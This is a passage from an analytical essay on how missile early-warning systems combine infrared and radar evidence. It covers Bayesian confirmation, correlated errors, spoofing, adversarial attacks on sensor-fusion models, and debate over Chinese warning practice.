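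A correlation this small is hard to notice. Among 10,000 harmless events, each detector would raise about 100 false alarms. On average, both would raise a false alarm on the same event once if they were independent, and eleven times if their correlation were 0.1. Engineers with good records could find the extra ten, but they have no comparable records for missed attacks.

Correcting for correlation is possible in principle. Kam, Zhu and Gray (1992), in *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems*, derived the best rule for combining correlated yes-or-no decisions. The rule uses the correlations among pairs of detectors, among triples, and so on. The number of correlations grows from one for two detectors to 1,013 for ten, and each must be estimated separately for attacks and for harmless events. Designing the detectors themselves is harder still.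 Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, describe the best solution for dependent observations as generally intractable.

Even perfect records would cover only natural errors, including those with a common cause. An enemy who deceives both sensors in a coordinated way creates a correlation between their errors that those records would not contain.

### How far a second report should move a decision-maker

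The probability that an alarm is real depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand, so a 95 percent detection rate does not mean that an alarm is 95 percent likely to be real. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is in an attack than in a harmless event. One report from the example has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. Two independent reports have a combined ratio of 95 × 95 = 9,025.

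With an error correlation of 0.1, the ratio for two reports is only about 830, because both detectors give false alarms on the same harmless event much more often.

| Chance of attack beforehand | After one report | After two independent reports | After two reports with correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% | 89% |

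On a quiet day, when the prior probability of an attack is one in a million, even two independent reports leave the probability below 1 percent. In a severe crisis, a single report raises it to about 50 percent. A spoofer would therefore do best in a crisis, because the prior probability of an attack is already much higher.

If the radar should have detected the missile by now and hasn't, its silence is evidence against an attack, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05. Together with an infrared report, that gives 95 × 0.05, or about 4.8. Before the missile would have risen above the radar's horizon, the radar's silence carries no information and the ratio stays at 95.

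*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of how the US command system should treat imperfect signals from radars and satellites, notes that the probabilities in such calculations may rest on so little evidence that they are themselves "fuzzy". The prior odds of a nuclear attack are surely the fuzziest number here. The calculation is still useful for comparing reports, because the likelihood ratios don't depend on the prior.

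The right rule also depends on what the alarm sets in motion. As Kallas explains, the average cost of errors is lowest if the alarm sounds whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

(probability of no attack / probability of attack) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack),

provided that correct decisions cost nothing. Two detectors can produce only three likelihood ratios in the example: 9,025 if both report an attack, 4.8 if one does, and 0.0026 if neither does. An AND rule is best when the threshold lies between 4.8 and 9,025, and an OR rule is best when it lies between 0.0026 and 4.8. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, the OR rule wins only if a missed attack costs more than about 2,000 times as much as a false alarm.

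That condition is easy to meet for a conference call among duty officers, because an unnecessary call does almost no harm, but not for a nuclear launch, where a false alarm could start the war the system exists to detect. It therefore makes sense to let one sensor trigger the early steps and to require two before anything irreversible, as US practice roughly does. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four possible response policies, including launch under attack and launch only on impact, and noted that the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning is.

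This calculation also gives a reason for Hart and Goldwater's recommendation to keep the job of judging whether the country is under attack separate from the job of responding. They defended the separation mostly on intuition and found little or no formal study of the question. In Bayesian terms, whoever judges the attack needs likelihood ratios and prior odds, and whoever responds also needs to weigh the consequences. A commander who did both under pressure might let the fear of losing the bombers affect how they read a radar track.

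### Weighting the verdicts

Counting votes treats all detectors alike, although some are better than others. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out the best way to combine verdicts from unequal detectors. If detector i catches a fraction dᵢ of attacks and mistakes a fraction fᵢ of harmless events for attacks, its report of an attack adds log(dᵢ / fᵢ) to the total, and the absence of a report adds log((1 − dᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)), which is negative. The alarm sounds if the total exceeds a threshold. These weights are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios above, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

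In the example, a report adds 4.55 to the total and silence subtracts 2.99, using natural logarithms. Both detectors have the same weights, so the method reduces to counting votes. If the radar instead misreads only 0.1 percent of harmless events, a radar report adds 6.86. The total is then 3.87 when only the radar reports and 1.56 when only the infrared detector does. If the threshold is 3, the radar can raise the alarm on its own and the infrared detector cannot.

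This is the right answer for accidental errors. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for combining sensor reports, lists the conditions: the detectors are fixed, their verdicts are independent once we know whether there is an attack, and their error rates are known. An enemy who exploits a blind spot violates the third condition and perhaps the second.

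The infrared detector shows how far off the weights can be. Under spoofing, it reports an attack 90 percent of the time when there is none, so the true likelihood ratio of its report is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. That is almost no evidence of an attack, but the system counts it as 95-to-1 evidence. Under evasion, the detector is silent in 90 percent of attacks and 99 percent of harmless events. Its silence has a true ratio of 0.91, which is almost no evidence either way, but the system counts it as 20-to-1 evidence against an attack. The detector with the best record also gets the largest weight, so an attacker gains the most by fooling it.

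Researchers have seen this happen in systems that check a person's identity by face and fingerprint. In *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues combined face and fingerprint match scores from 517 people using a likelihood-ratio rule, which is optimal if the score distributions are known exactly. They set one system to accept 1 percent of impostors, then simulated an impostor who presents a fake fingerprint and a real face. The system accepted more than half of these impostors even when the fake was poor, with scores just over 15 percent of the way from a typical impostor's to the genuine user's.

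Faking the face was less effective than faking the fingerprint, though acceptance could still exceed 10 percent. The fingerprint matcher separated genuine users from impostors more cleanly, so the optimal rule gave its score more weight and let a strong fingerprint score make up for a poor face score. A strict AND rule, with a separate pass mark for each trait, would still have rejected most impostors who faked the fingerprint, because their faces would not have matched.

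These were simulated fakes in a biometric system, and a missile track is much harder to imitate than a match score. But the same mechanism applies to missile warning, because any rule that lets strong evidence from one sensor outweigh the lack of a detection from another is less resistant to spoofing than the AND rule.

One remedy is to include deception in the calculation. Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, extended the likelihood-ratio rule to account for how secure each biometric is. A similar correction for missile warning would include the probability of a deception when there is no attack. Suppose this probability is 1 in 1,000 and the deception always fools both sensors. The likelihood ratio of two reports then falls from 9,025 to about 820. Adding sensors would not help much, because the ratio cannot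 exceed 1,000 if the deception fools all of them. Nobody has data from which to estimate the 1 in 1,000, but leaving deception out of the calculation sets its probability at zero, which is unlikely to be a safer guess.

Another approach is to keep updating the estimates of the error rates. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a system that estimates each detector's error rates by comparing its decisions with the combined decision of the others. If one detector starts to misreport, its weight falls. But with only two detectors, each can be checked only against the other, and a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. An enemy might also use false reports to lower a working sensor's weight before a real attack.

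Weighting can recover only so much. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) proves that an enemy who controls half of a network of identical sensors can make the combined reports useless, assuming the system doesn't know which sensors the enemy controls. In a two-sensor system, the enemy would need to control only one. If both sensors were otherwise perfect and an enemy inverted one of them, crews would see one report of an attack and one of nothing, whether or not missiles were flying. Infrared and radar are not identical, so crews might have other reasons to distrust one of them, but they could not tell from the reports alone which one was wrong.

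### Two detectors under a fixed rule form one boundary

An attacker facing two detectors faces a single decision boundary, because a fixed calculation turns the data from both sensors into one answer. Suppose the infrared detector computes a score s₁ and reports an attack if s₁ reaches the threshold t₁, and the radar does the same with s₂ and t₂. The AND rule raises the alarm exactly when the smaller of s₁ − t₁ and s₂ − t₂ is at least zero, and the OR rule raises it exactly when the larger is at least zero. A weighted rule adds up the weighted verdicts and compares the total with a threshold.

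The combined boundary is harder to learn than that of one detector, because an attacker has to work out how the same object would appear to two sensors with different physics, at different times, without feedback from either. This is probably the largest obstacle that dual phenomenology creates for a spoofer. But the same data always produce the same answer, so an attacker who has found a gap can expect it to be there on the day of the attack.

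Keeping the combining rule secret would add little protection. Viswanathan and Varshney show that, for independent observations, the best rule never cancels an alarm because one more detector reports an attack. For two detectors, only six rules have this property: always raise the alarm, never raise it, follow the infrared detector, follow the radar, AND, and OR. The first two are useless, so an attacker would have four to consider, and the United States has published its preference for confirmation by both sensors. Four detectors allow 168 such rules and five allow 7,581, but many would perform badly.

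There is usually no reason to choose the rule at random when errors are accidental, because noise does not adapt to the detector. Viswanathan and Varshney report that, for continuous sensor data, letting each sensor randomize independently does no better than the best fixed rule.

A rule that is optimal against noise can be a poor choice against an enemy who knows it. A result in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) explains why. The paper analyzes a game in which a defender chooses a classifier and an attacker chooses what to send past it, with spam and bank fraud as the main examples. A stable outcome exists only if both sides randomize, because the attacker would pick whatever a fixed classifier missed and the defender would block an attack that never changed. The result applies less directly to missile warning, since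 fraudsters can try many times and learn from the results, while a state planning a nuclear strike cannot.

### Graded confidence and human judgment

A yes-or-no verdict discards information, because a track that barely crosses the threshold counts as much as an unmistakable one. Abdelkader and colleagues found that systems generally perform better if sensors pass on a score or a probability instead, especially when signals are weak. Thomopoulos and colleagues found that adding a few bits about the quality of each verdict brought performance close to that of a central processor with all the data.

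To see how this softens an AND rule in the example, suppose each detector reports an attack with either high or low confidence. High-confidence reports occur in 50 percent of attacks and 0.02 percent of harmless events, and low-confidence reports in 45 percent and 0.98 percent. Each detector therefore still reports an attack in 95 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless events. The softened rule raises the alarm if both detectors report an attack, or if either one does so with high confidence.

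| Situation | Strict AND | Softened AND |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks caught | 90.25% | 95.25% |
| Ordinary false alarms | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Attacks caught under infrared evasion | 9.5% | 54.5% |
| False alarms under low-confidence infrared spoofing | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| False alarms under high-confidence infrared spoofing | 0.9% | 90% |

(The evasion row assumes that any remaining infrared reports have low confidence.) When errors are accidental, the softened rule halves the number of missed attacks and keeps false alarms rare. It also recovers much of the detection ability lost to evasion, because a clear radar track no longer needs infrared support. But if the enemy can fake a high-confidence signal, the softened rule fails against spoofing as badly as an OR rule.

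The Mount Hebo alarm showed that a high-confidence warning can be wrong even when no enemy is trying to fool the sensor. A detector is often confidently wrong about inputs in its blind spot, because its score measures how closely an input resembles the attacks it was built to recognize, not how unusual the input is.

Another way to soften the rule is to allow a third answer, "wait". Kallas describes a procedure by the statistician Abraham Wald that uses two thresholds. The system raises the alarm if the ratio is above the upper threshold, dismisses the event if it is below the lower one, and collects more data if it is in between. If designers accept a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and a miss rate of 1 percent, Wald's formulas put the thresholds at 990 and about 0.01. A single infrared report gives a ratio of 95, so the system waits. If radar also reports, the system raises the alarm. If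 radar stays silent, the ratio falls to 4.8 and the system still waits, whereas a strict AND rule would dismiss the event.

US warning conferences work in a similar way. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes the same choice for an intelligence analyst, who can alert a decision-maker now or wait until more is known. But the evidence may never leave the middle range. An evader could succeed by keeping the system undecided until the missiles arrived, without making it dismiss the attack.

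People can also use evidence that no detector reports, as Petrov did in 1983. A commander can consider whether there is a crisis, whether a test was scheduled, or whether one sensor has been behaving strangely, and can take an unconfirmed report seriously without treating it as proof. This makes the decision harder for an attacker to predict than a written AND rule, but also harder for the defender, because commanders differ and nobody has measured how often they would accept a skillful deception or dismiss a real attack that only one sensor had seen.

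## When infrared and radar evidence are no longer independent

Confirmation by a second sensor is worth much less if the two sensors tend to make the same mistakes. In the example above, an error correlation of only 0.1 made joint false alarms about eleven times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event makes supposedly independent detectors fail together. The common causes in 1979 and 1980 were faults in the computers downstream of the sensors. Others are explosions in space, unusual flight paths, one sensor directing another, and learned models that merge the data from both.

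### Nuclear explosions in space

A high-altitude nuclear explosion can degrade both radars and satellites. Its radiation knocks electrons loose from atoms in the upper atmosphere, and the ionized air can absorb radar waves. The size of the effect depends on the explosion's energy and altitude and on the radar's wavelength, according to *Chapter X Radio and Radar Effects*, part of the standard US text on nuclear weapons effects. In *A Route to Armageddon*, a lecture on Russian early warning, Postol (2022) estimates that a radar like the one at Cape Cod could not search the sky behind such an explosion for tens of minutes.

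Damage to satellites can take longer to appear. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 1962 US test called Starfish released high-energy electrons that disabled at least seven satellites within a few months. Military satellites usually have better shielding than commercial ones, but *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that no practical shielding fully protects a satellite from a large enough explosion nearby. The Defense Support Program satellites were in geosynchronous orbit, far above the low orbits where Starfish did its damage, and their successors also orbit high. A single explosion would therefore probably blank some radars for a while and leave most of the infrared coverage intact.

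This failure would at least be hard to overlook. US attack warning also includes space-based sensors that detect nuclear explosions, as War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes, so crews would know why a radar had stopped reporting. The software also has to account for the blinding, because a blinded radar is silent whether or not missiles are coming, and its silence is therefore no evidence against an attack. A strict AND rule requires both sensors to report a threat, so it would dismiss the attack.

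### Missiles that one sensor detects late or barely at all

Dual phenomenology works best for ballistic missiles, which burn brightly at launch and then climb high enough for distant radars to track them. A hypersonic glider also launches on a rocket, so satellites can detect the launch. But it then flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so the Earth's curvature hides it from ground radar for longer. It can also change course, so early tracking can't establish where it will land. Infrared and radar can still confirm each other, but they do so later, which leaves less time to respond.

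Cruise missiles are even harder to detect because they fly low and their engines give off far less heat than a ballistic missile's motor. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Space Sensors 2023* (2023) warns that an inadequate set of sensors would in some scenarios keep US forces from countering the newer missiles consistently. That warning is mainly about missile defense, which needs more precise tracking than an alert does. Saltini and colleagues point out that radar aircraft can detect low-flying objects and fill gaps in ground coverage. But airborne and ground radar rely on the same physics, so agreement between them is not dual phenomenology.

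A strict two-sensor rule might therefore never raise the alarm for a cruise missile attack. Dropping the rule for these missiles would let a single sensor's mistake count as an attack. Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom, who studied Chinese early warning for the Jamestown Foundation in April 2026, think that China wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft in order to shoot them down, not to launch nuclear weapons before they arrive. One sensor may be enough for that, because firing an interceptor by mistake usually does much less harm than firing a nuclear missile. Many cruise missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead and look the same in flight, so even perfect tracking would not show which kind they carry.

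### Lost sensors and cueing

Sensors also break down or go offline for maintenance. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction covers the reporting of outages and the use of backup modes after a catastrophic failure, according to the Nautilus Institute. If one sensor type is missing, crews using an AND rule must either wait for a report that cannot come or rely on the remaining sensor, which gives up the rule's protection against false alarms and spoofing. When judging an alarm, crews therefore need to know which sensors were working.

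Russia has had this problem for years. Postol calculates that its older infrared satellites could watch around the clock only if nine were working. All nine were in place in January 1995, when a research rocket launched from Norway set off a Russian alert. Postol calls the case "the dog that didn't bark", presumably because the satellites showed no American launches to match the radar track. In a 2022 lecture, Postol listed only four satellites of the newer Tundra type and estimated that radar would give Russian leaders seven to eight minutes' warning of a submarine-launched attack. Russian experts quoted in the lecture were more confident and had expected the new constellation to be complete by 2020. If Postol is right, Russia might sometimes have only radar evidence and very little time to confirm it.

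Even when both sensors work, one can influence the other through cueing, in which one sensor's report is used to point the other. A cued radar can concentrate its energy on a small patch of sky and detect fainter objects. Suppose its operators also lower the alarm threshold there, so that the radar catches 98 percent of attacks instead of 95 but mistakes 5 percent of harmless events for attacks instead of 1. The likelihood ratio of two reports falls from 95 × 95, or 9,025, to 95 × (0.98 / 0.05), or about 1,860. Two reports are still strong evidence of an attack, but a calculation that treats the radar as uncued would overstate that evidence almost fivefold.

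Cueing does much more damage if the radar looks only where the satellite has reported something, because an attack that evades the infrared detector then escapes the radar too. If evasion leaves the infrared detector a 10 percent chance of catching the attack, an OR rule also catches only 10 percent, compared with 95.5 percent when the radar searches by itself. The large US warning radars do search by themselves. This made the Mount Hebo false alarm possible, but it would also let a radar catch an attack that the satellites had missed.

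### Do two infrared satellites count as two phenomena?

When radar is unavailable or late, a second infrared measurement might seem a good substitute. The 2011 instruction relies on stereo infrared coverage, in which two satellites observe the same event from different directions. According to Postol, later Defense Support Program satellites could also observe two infrared wavelengths.

Viewing the same area from a second satellite and comparing brightness at different wavelengths both remove some false alarms. Sunlight reflects off a cloud mainly in certain directions, so a glint that resembles a launch from one satellite's position may be invisible from another's. A second satellite in a different position might well have exposed the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Comparing wavelengths helps because sunlight and hot exhaust differ in how bright they are at each one.

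But a source that really is as hot as a rocket will look hot from both directions and may look hot at both wavelengths. The two wavelengths also share a telescope and its electronics. In the system Postol describes, each satellite discarded most of its measurements on board, cutting 34 million samples a second to about 22,000 returns. Software on the ground then removed the background, looked for detections that lined up like a moving missile, and compared the resulting track with those of known missiles. A fault in the onboard processing could affect both wavelengths, and a fault in the ground software could affect every satellite.

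To judge whether two sources are independent, it is more useful to ask which errors they share than whether they use different "phenomenologies", a word people use loosely. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* applies it to data from several radars. Two infrared satellites make nearly independent errors about cloud glints, but nearly identical errors about a hot object that is not a missile. They therefore protect better than one satellite against accidental false alarms. It is safer to count them as one against a spoofer, who would look for a signal that fools both. Sensors that detect nuclear explosions measure something different, but they can't confirm an attack until a weapon has gone off.

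### Where fusion hides the source of a verdict

Fusion means combining data or verdicts from several sensors into one assessment. Suppose x₁ is the infrared data and x₂ is the radar data. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where a system can combine them.

| Design | What the system computes | Where the source of the verdict gets lost |
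|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | F(x₁, x₂) | At the start, when the model mixes the raw data |
| Feature fusion | h(g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂)) | In the middle, when h mixes the two sets of features |
| Late fusion | C(v₁(x₁), v₂(x₂)) | Nowhere, if the system stores v₁ and v₂ |

In early fusion, one model F receives both kinds of data from the beginning, so there is never a separate infrared or radar verdict. In feature fusion, g₁ and g₂ first turn each sensor's data into features, which are lists of numbers that summarize patterns in the data. The features still belong to one sensor, but a crew member couldn't read "attack" or "no attack" from them. In late fusion, the rule C combines two complete verdicts, v₁ and v₂. Dual phenomenology is a form of late fusion in which C is roughly an AND rule and people check the result.

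These names are not standardized. Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation*, call their system late fusion, but it combines features from each sensor before making a decision, which is feature fusion by the definitions above. A contractor could therefore promise "late fusion" and deliver a system that doesn't show a separate result for each sensor.

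Engineers can try to determine afterward which sensor an output came from by removing one sensor's data and seeing how much the output changes. Hosseini and colleagues used this test to measure how much their model relied on each sensor. The test is useful, but it doesn't show what an independent detector would have reported. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) compared models trained on text and images with models trained on text alone. When the images were missing, the jointly trained models did worse than the text-only ones, partly because they had come to depend on links between the two inputs.

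The mixing also gets worse with depth. *MERP* (2026), a paper on recognizing emotions from several kinds of data, compared a model's internal state with one input missing to its state with all inputs present. The similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.92 after the first fusion layer and 0.79 after the sixth. With only one input left, it fell from 0.72 to 0.48. Hiding the infrared data from a fused warning model might therefore disturb the radar evidence too, so a weak response would not prove that the radar had detected nothing.

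### What happens when one input is wrong

Many tests of fused models come from research on self-driving cars. A car's sensors observe the same street at the same moment, whereas infrared satellites and warning radars observe different stages of a missile's flight. The tests show ways a fused model can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often a missile-warning model would.

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested a feature-fusion model that finds cars using three inputs: a camera image, distances from lidar (a laser scanner), and distances estimated from a pair of cameras. The model scored 93.5 out of 100 on normal data. The researchers then altered one input at a time in the way that would hurt the model most. Even though the other two inputs were intact, the score fell to 14.3 with an altered camera image, 3.6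 with altered camera-based distances, and 1.6 with altered lidar data.

Separate models did no better when the researchers averaged their outputs. The score fell from 93.6 to between 3.1 and 12.6. Averaging sets no limit on how much one model can affect the result. If two models give an object scores of +3 and a third gives it −20, the average is about −4.7 and the system misses the object, although a majority vote would have found it. Keeping separate verdicts lets people trace a mistake to a sensor, but whether one sensor can overrule the rest still depends on the combining rule.

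The alterations in that experiment were digital and designed with full knowledge of the model. Milder damage can also make a model much less accurate. Zhou and colleagues blurred the camera images going into five published camera-radar models and left the radar data alone. At the strongest setting of one type of blur, precision fell from 0.473 to 0.353 for an object detector called CRN and from 0.363 to 0.272 for another called RADIANT. The average error of one model that estimates distances rose fivefold.

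Corrupting the radar data had much less effect. In a separate set of tests, removing 70 percent of the radar points lowered CRN's precision only from 0.575 to 0.559. The small drop mostly reflects how little these detectors rely on radar, rather than robustness. They commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. Because of this built-in cueing, the radar can rarely detect an object that the camera has missed. A missile-warning model that used infrared detections to select radar tracks would have the same weakness, even if its designers described it as using both sensors.

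The sensor a model relies on most depends on its training data as well as on physics. *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2025) tested detectors that combine infrared and ordinary camera images. The precision of one that relied heavily on infrared fell to 28.4 percent when it had only the camera images, while a redesigned model reached 37.8 percent. On another dataset, the camera images mattered more, partly because the objects to find included traffic lights. The training data for a warning model would contain many test launches and no nuclear attack, so the model could give too much weight to the sensor that is most informative in tests.

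Fusion can also fail when every sensor is working. The 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* cites an experiment in which delaying the lidar data by a single frame cut the precision of object detection by 88.5 percent. Infrared and radar normally detect a missile minutes apart, so a warning model would have to match the two detections across time, and a matching error could spoil good data from both. The survey also cites experiments in which a single physical object fooled camera and lidar together, so sensors that rely on different physics can still be deceived at once, though it is harder to do.

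### How much training can recover

Training can reduce a model's dependence on any one sensor. Yang and colleagues added a small network that compares the three inputs and estimates which one, if any, is inconsistent with the others. The model then gives more weight to a combination that leaves out the suspect input. They trained these added parts on data with one input altered at a time.

| Input altered | Standard model | Model with robust training | Model that never used the altered input |
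|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 90.6 | – |
| Camera image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Lidar distances | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Camera-based distances | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |

The scores are for finding cars. The training recovered most of the loss, even though the researchers calculated the alterations with full knowledge of the defense, but it lowered scores on normal data by about three points. The last column is a best case because it assumes somebody already knows which input is bad.

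One reason to expect less from this method in missile warning is that it needs a majority, which infrared and radar alone can't provide when they disagree. Zhou and colleagues suggest also comparing each sensor with a prediction based on the preceding moments, but haven't tested this. It might work for a missile that both sensors have been tracking, but would be of little use at the first detection.

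The second reason is that the comparison works best when the inputs contain much of the same information. In the driving test, the added network identified the altered input at least 93 percent of the time. In a test on kitchen videos, whose images, motion and sound overlap less, it did so 73 to 89 percent of the time. The standard model's accuracy at naming the action had fallen from 30 percent to zero, and the training raised it only to between 17 and 22 percent. Infrared and radar are probably closer to the kitchen case. They were chosen because they measure different things, and that difference makes it harder for a model to detect when one of them is giving false data about the same event.

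Other methods train a model to cope with missing or degraded sensors. Hosseini and colleagues combined camera, lidar and position data to predict which of 64 radio beams would best reach a moving car. During training, they randomly removed or degraded sensors and gave each sensor its own output, so that the model learned to make a usable prediction from each one. This training raised accuracy by 32 percentage points when the lidar was missing and the camera image was blurred. It also helped when the damage was worse than any in the training data. With all sensors working, accuracy was about 49 percent, slightly better than without the training.

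Random damage is a much easier test than damage chosen by an enemy looking for the worst case. Hosseini and colleagues also expect reliable results only where training has covered the relevant conditions. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) presents a model that estimates how far to trust each type of medical data, but cautions that its guarantees "do not imply that every corruption will be detected". The guarantees depend on the trust estimates, which the model also has to learn.

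### The case for fusion

Despite these weaknesses, there are good reasons to fuse infrared and radar data. Fusion can detect an attack that produces only a faint signal in each sensor. Suppose the noise in each sensor's reading has a standard deviation of 1, and a faint launch raises each reading by 2. A single sensor with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would detect 37 percent of such launches. The table compares two ways of using both sensors, each set to the same overall false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

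| Situation | Adding the two readings | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Faint launches caught | 69% | 58% |
| Faint launches caught if one sensor gets no signal | 18% | 8% |
| False alarms if a spoofer raises one reading by 5 | 89% | 10% |

Adding the readings catches more launches than the AND rule because two moderately high readings can be convincing together even if neither is alone. It also loses less when one sensor gets no signal. But a strong false signal in one sensor is usually enough to raise the alarm, whereas under the AND rule the other sensor must also give a false reading. A trained model can combine the readings in more complex ways, but it involves the same choice about how far one sensor can make up for the other.

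Fusion can also save time. A fused system doesn't have to wait until each sensor's data is strong enough on its own, and software can match satellite detections with radar tracks faster than people can. Saltini and colleagues describe such matching as a way to filter out false alarms. A few extra minutes could let a president wait for better information.

Tolerance of a lost sensor is also an advantage, but it depends on which sensor fails. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports a precision of 0.674 for a driving model with camera and lidar, and 0.645 with lidar alone. The best camera-only result in the comparison was 0.35, from a different model. *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) notes that research on missing sensors remains limited for systems that combine infrared and visible images. Under a strict AND rule,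 losing either sensor stops every alarm.

These benefits matter most for finding possible attacks and tracking real ones. They are a weaker argument for treating the fused result as confirmation, because confirmation is supposed to catch mistakes by the system that raised the first alarm.

### Why fusion may displace dual phenomenology in China

Richter and Tom judge that China "likely lacks dual phenomenology safeguards" for its early warning counterstrike posture, under which it would launch nuclear weapons before an enemy's first strike detonates. They question how the Chinese military would use its satellites and radars, not whether it has them.

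Part of the argument is that China puts speed first. Its nuclear force was small for decades, and official writings treat a fast response as a way to keep the weapons from being destroyed. According to a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, the Chinese writers, unlike US military analysts, worried mainly about missed detections. In 2025, China's National Defense University praised the head of a Rocket Force research office for removing security measures that slowed command and control. This suggests that a two-sensor requirement would meet resistance if it slowed the response, though it doesn't rule one out.

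Chinese studies of false alarms mostly propose better signal processing, not new rules for decision-makers. Several researchers linked to the military, including some associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have worked on fusing data from many sensors to recognize ballistic missiles. Some Chinese analysts also hope that AI will help separate real alarms from false ones and leave more time to decide. Richter and Tom worry that operators with minutes to act would trust a high-confidence fused result instead of waiting for two separate ones. If the system no longer showed which sensor had detected what, operators couldn't check for two separate detections.

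Three kinds of evidence would point the other way:

- Chinese sources might describe fused results as advice and not as the basis for using nuclear weapons.
- Developers might build separate algorithms that each assess data from one type of sensor.
- Leaders might discuss the risk of false alarms more often, which would make political or regulatory safeguards more likely.

Richter and Tom found few of these signs. They acknowledge that fusion doesn't rule out a two-sensor requirement, and that high-confidence judgments about such a secret system are difficult. Their conclusion, which is more cautious than their summary, is that China does not seem to be pursuing robust requirements "as a strategic priority".

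The cautious version is easier to defend, because journal articles show what researchers are studying, not what officers must do when an alarm sounds, and a government could keep a confirmation rule secret. Research on fusion is weak evidence by itself, since in 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for software to fuse satellite and radar data while the United States still relied on dual phenomenology. The Chinese emphasis on speed and avoiding missed attacks is stronger evidence, because it would give the military a reason to prefer a fused verdict.

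Some Chinese experts take false alarms seriously. In 2021, a writer in the military's official newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden both affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in 2024, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to maintain automated retaliation. But a human decision-maker who receives only a single verdict fused from both sensors has no second source to check it against.

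### Keeping the two lines of evidence separate

A warning system can use fusion and still keep independent confirmation if it processes infrared and radar separately, all the way from raw data to a result that crews can see. A fused model could run alongside them and alert crews to faint or confusing events. Its output would not count as a second confirmation, because it would draw on the same data.

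Separate models are not enough if they learn from the same mistakes. Suppose engineers label radar tracks as missiles whenever the infrared system reported a launch. The radar model would then learn to copy some of the infrared system's errors, although it never receives infrared data in operation. This can easily happen, because labels are expensive. *DOD-SA* (2025) makes a good case for giving separate object positions for infrared and visible images, but its method trains on labels from only one of the two. For missile warning, developers could label each sensor's data from launch records or from that sensor's own measurements. They would also have to avoid training one model to imitate the other, a technique that some researchers use to improve camera-radar detectors. (Several models that all use one sensor's data can share blind spots too, which is a separate problem.)

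Having separate teams build the infrared and radar models would make shared errors less likely. Two models built by one group may share simulations, software libraries and assumptions about what an attack looks like. If the simulated attack is wrong, both models can be wrong in the same way, even though one uses infrared data and the other uses radar. Different teams will still read some of the same intelligence about foreign missiles, so some common causes of error would remain.

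Crews also need separate displays fed directly by each chain, so that they can compare the data as officers did in June 1980. A display that shows one fused track with a confidence of 98 percent would not allow that comparison. A better display would show whether each sensor had detected the object, whether it had been working and able to detect it, and whether data from the other sensor had directed its search. Crews could then distinguish a radar that searched and found nothing from one that could not have detected the object, and an independent detection from a cued one.

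Engineers can test part of the separation between the radar and infrared processing chains without knowing what a real attack would look like. They can replay the same radar data several times while changing or removing the infrared data. If the radar verdict changes, the chains are connected, whether by design or by accident. The test can't find errors that the two models learned from shared labels or simulations, so engineers would also have to trace where the training data came from.

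## Ensembles of different models and the blind spots they share

In an ensemble, several models examine the same data. If three models score the same infrared track, the system can average the scores and compare the average with a threshold, or turn each score into a yes or no and follow the majority. Either way, the ensemble works within the infrared chain or the radar chain, so a warning system could use ensembles and still keep the two kinds of evidence separate.

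An ensemble helps only if its members fail on different inputs. Two models can outvote a third that has a blind spot, but if all three share the blind spot, they will all vote for the wrong answer. If the ensemble averages its members' outputs instead, one very confident model can outweigh the rest. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that an averaged ensemble can be easier to fool than its weakest member. This could happen if two models each miss a different type of attack and each is more confident when it is wrong than the other is when it is right, because their average would then miss both types.

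An ensemble also cannot correct errors caused by missing or ambiguous sensor data, because all its members receive the same data. If a satellite never recorded the exhaust, or if a decoy really burns like a missile, adding more models does not help.

### Why separately written programs fail together

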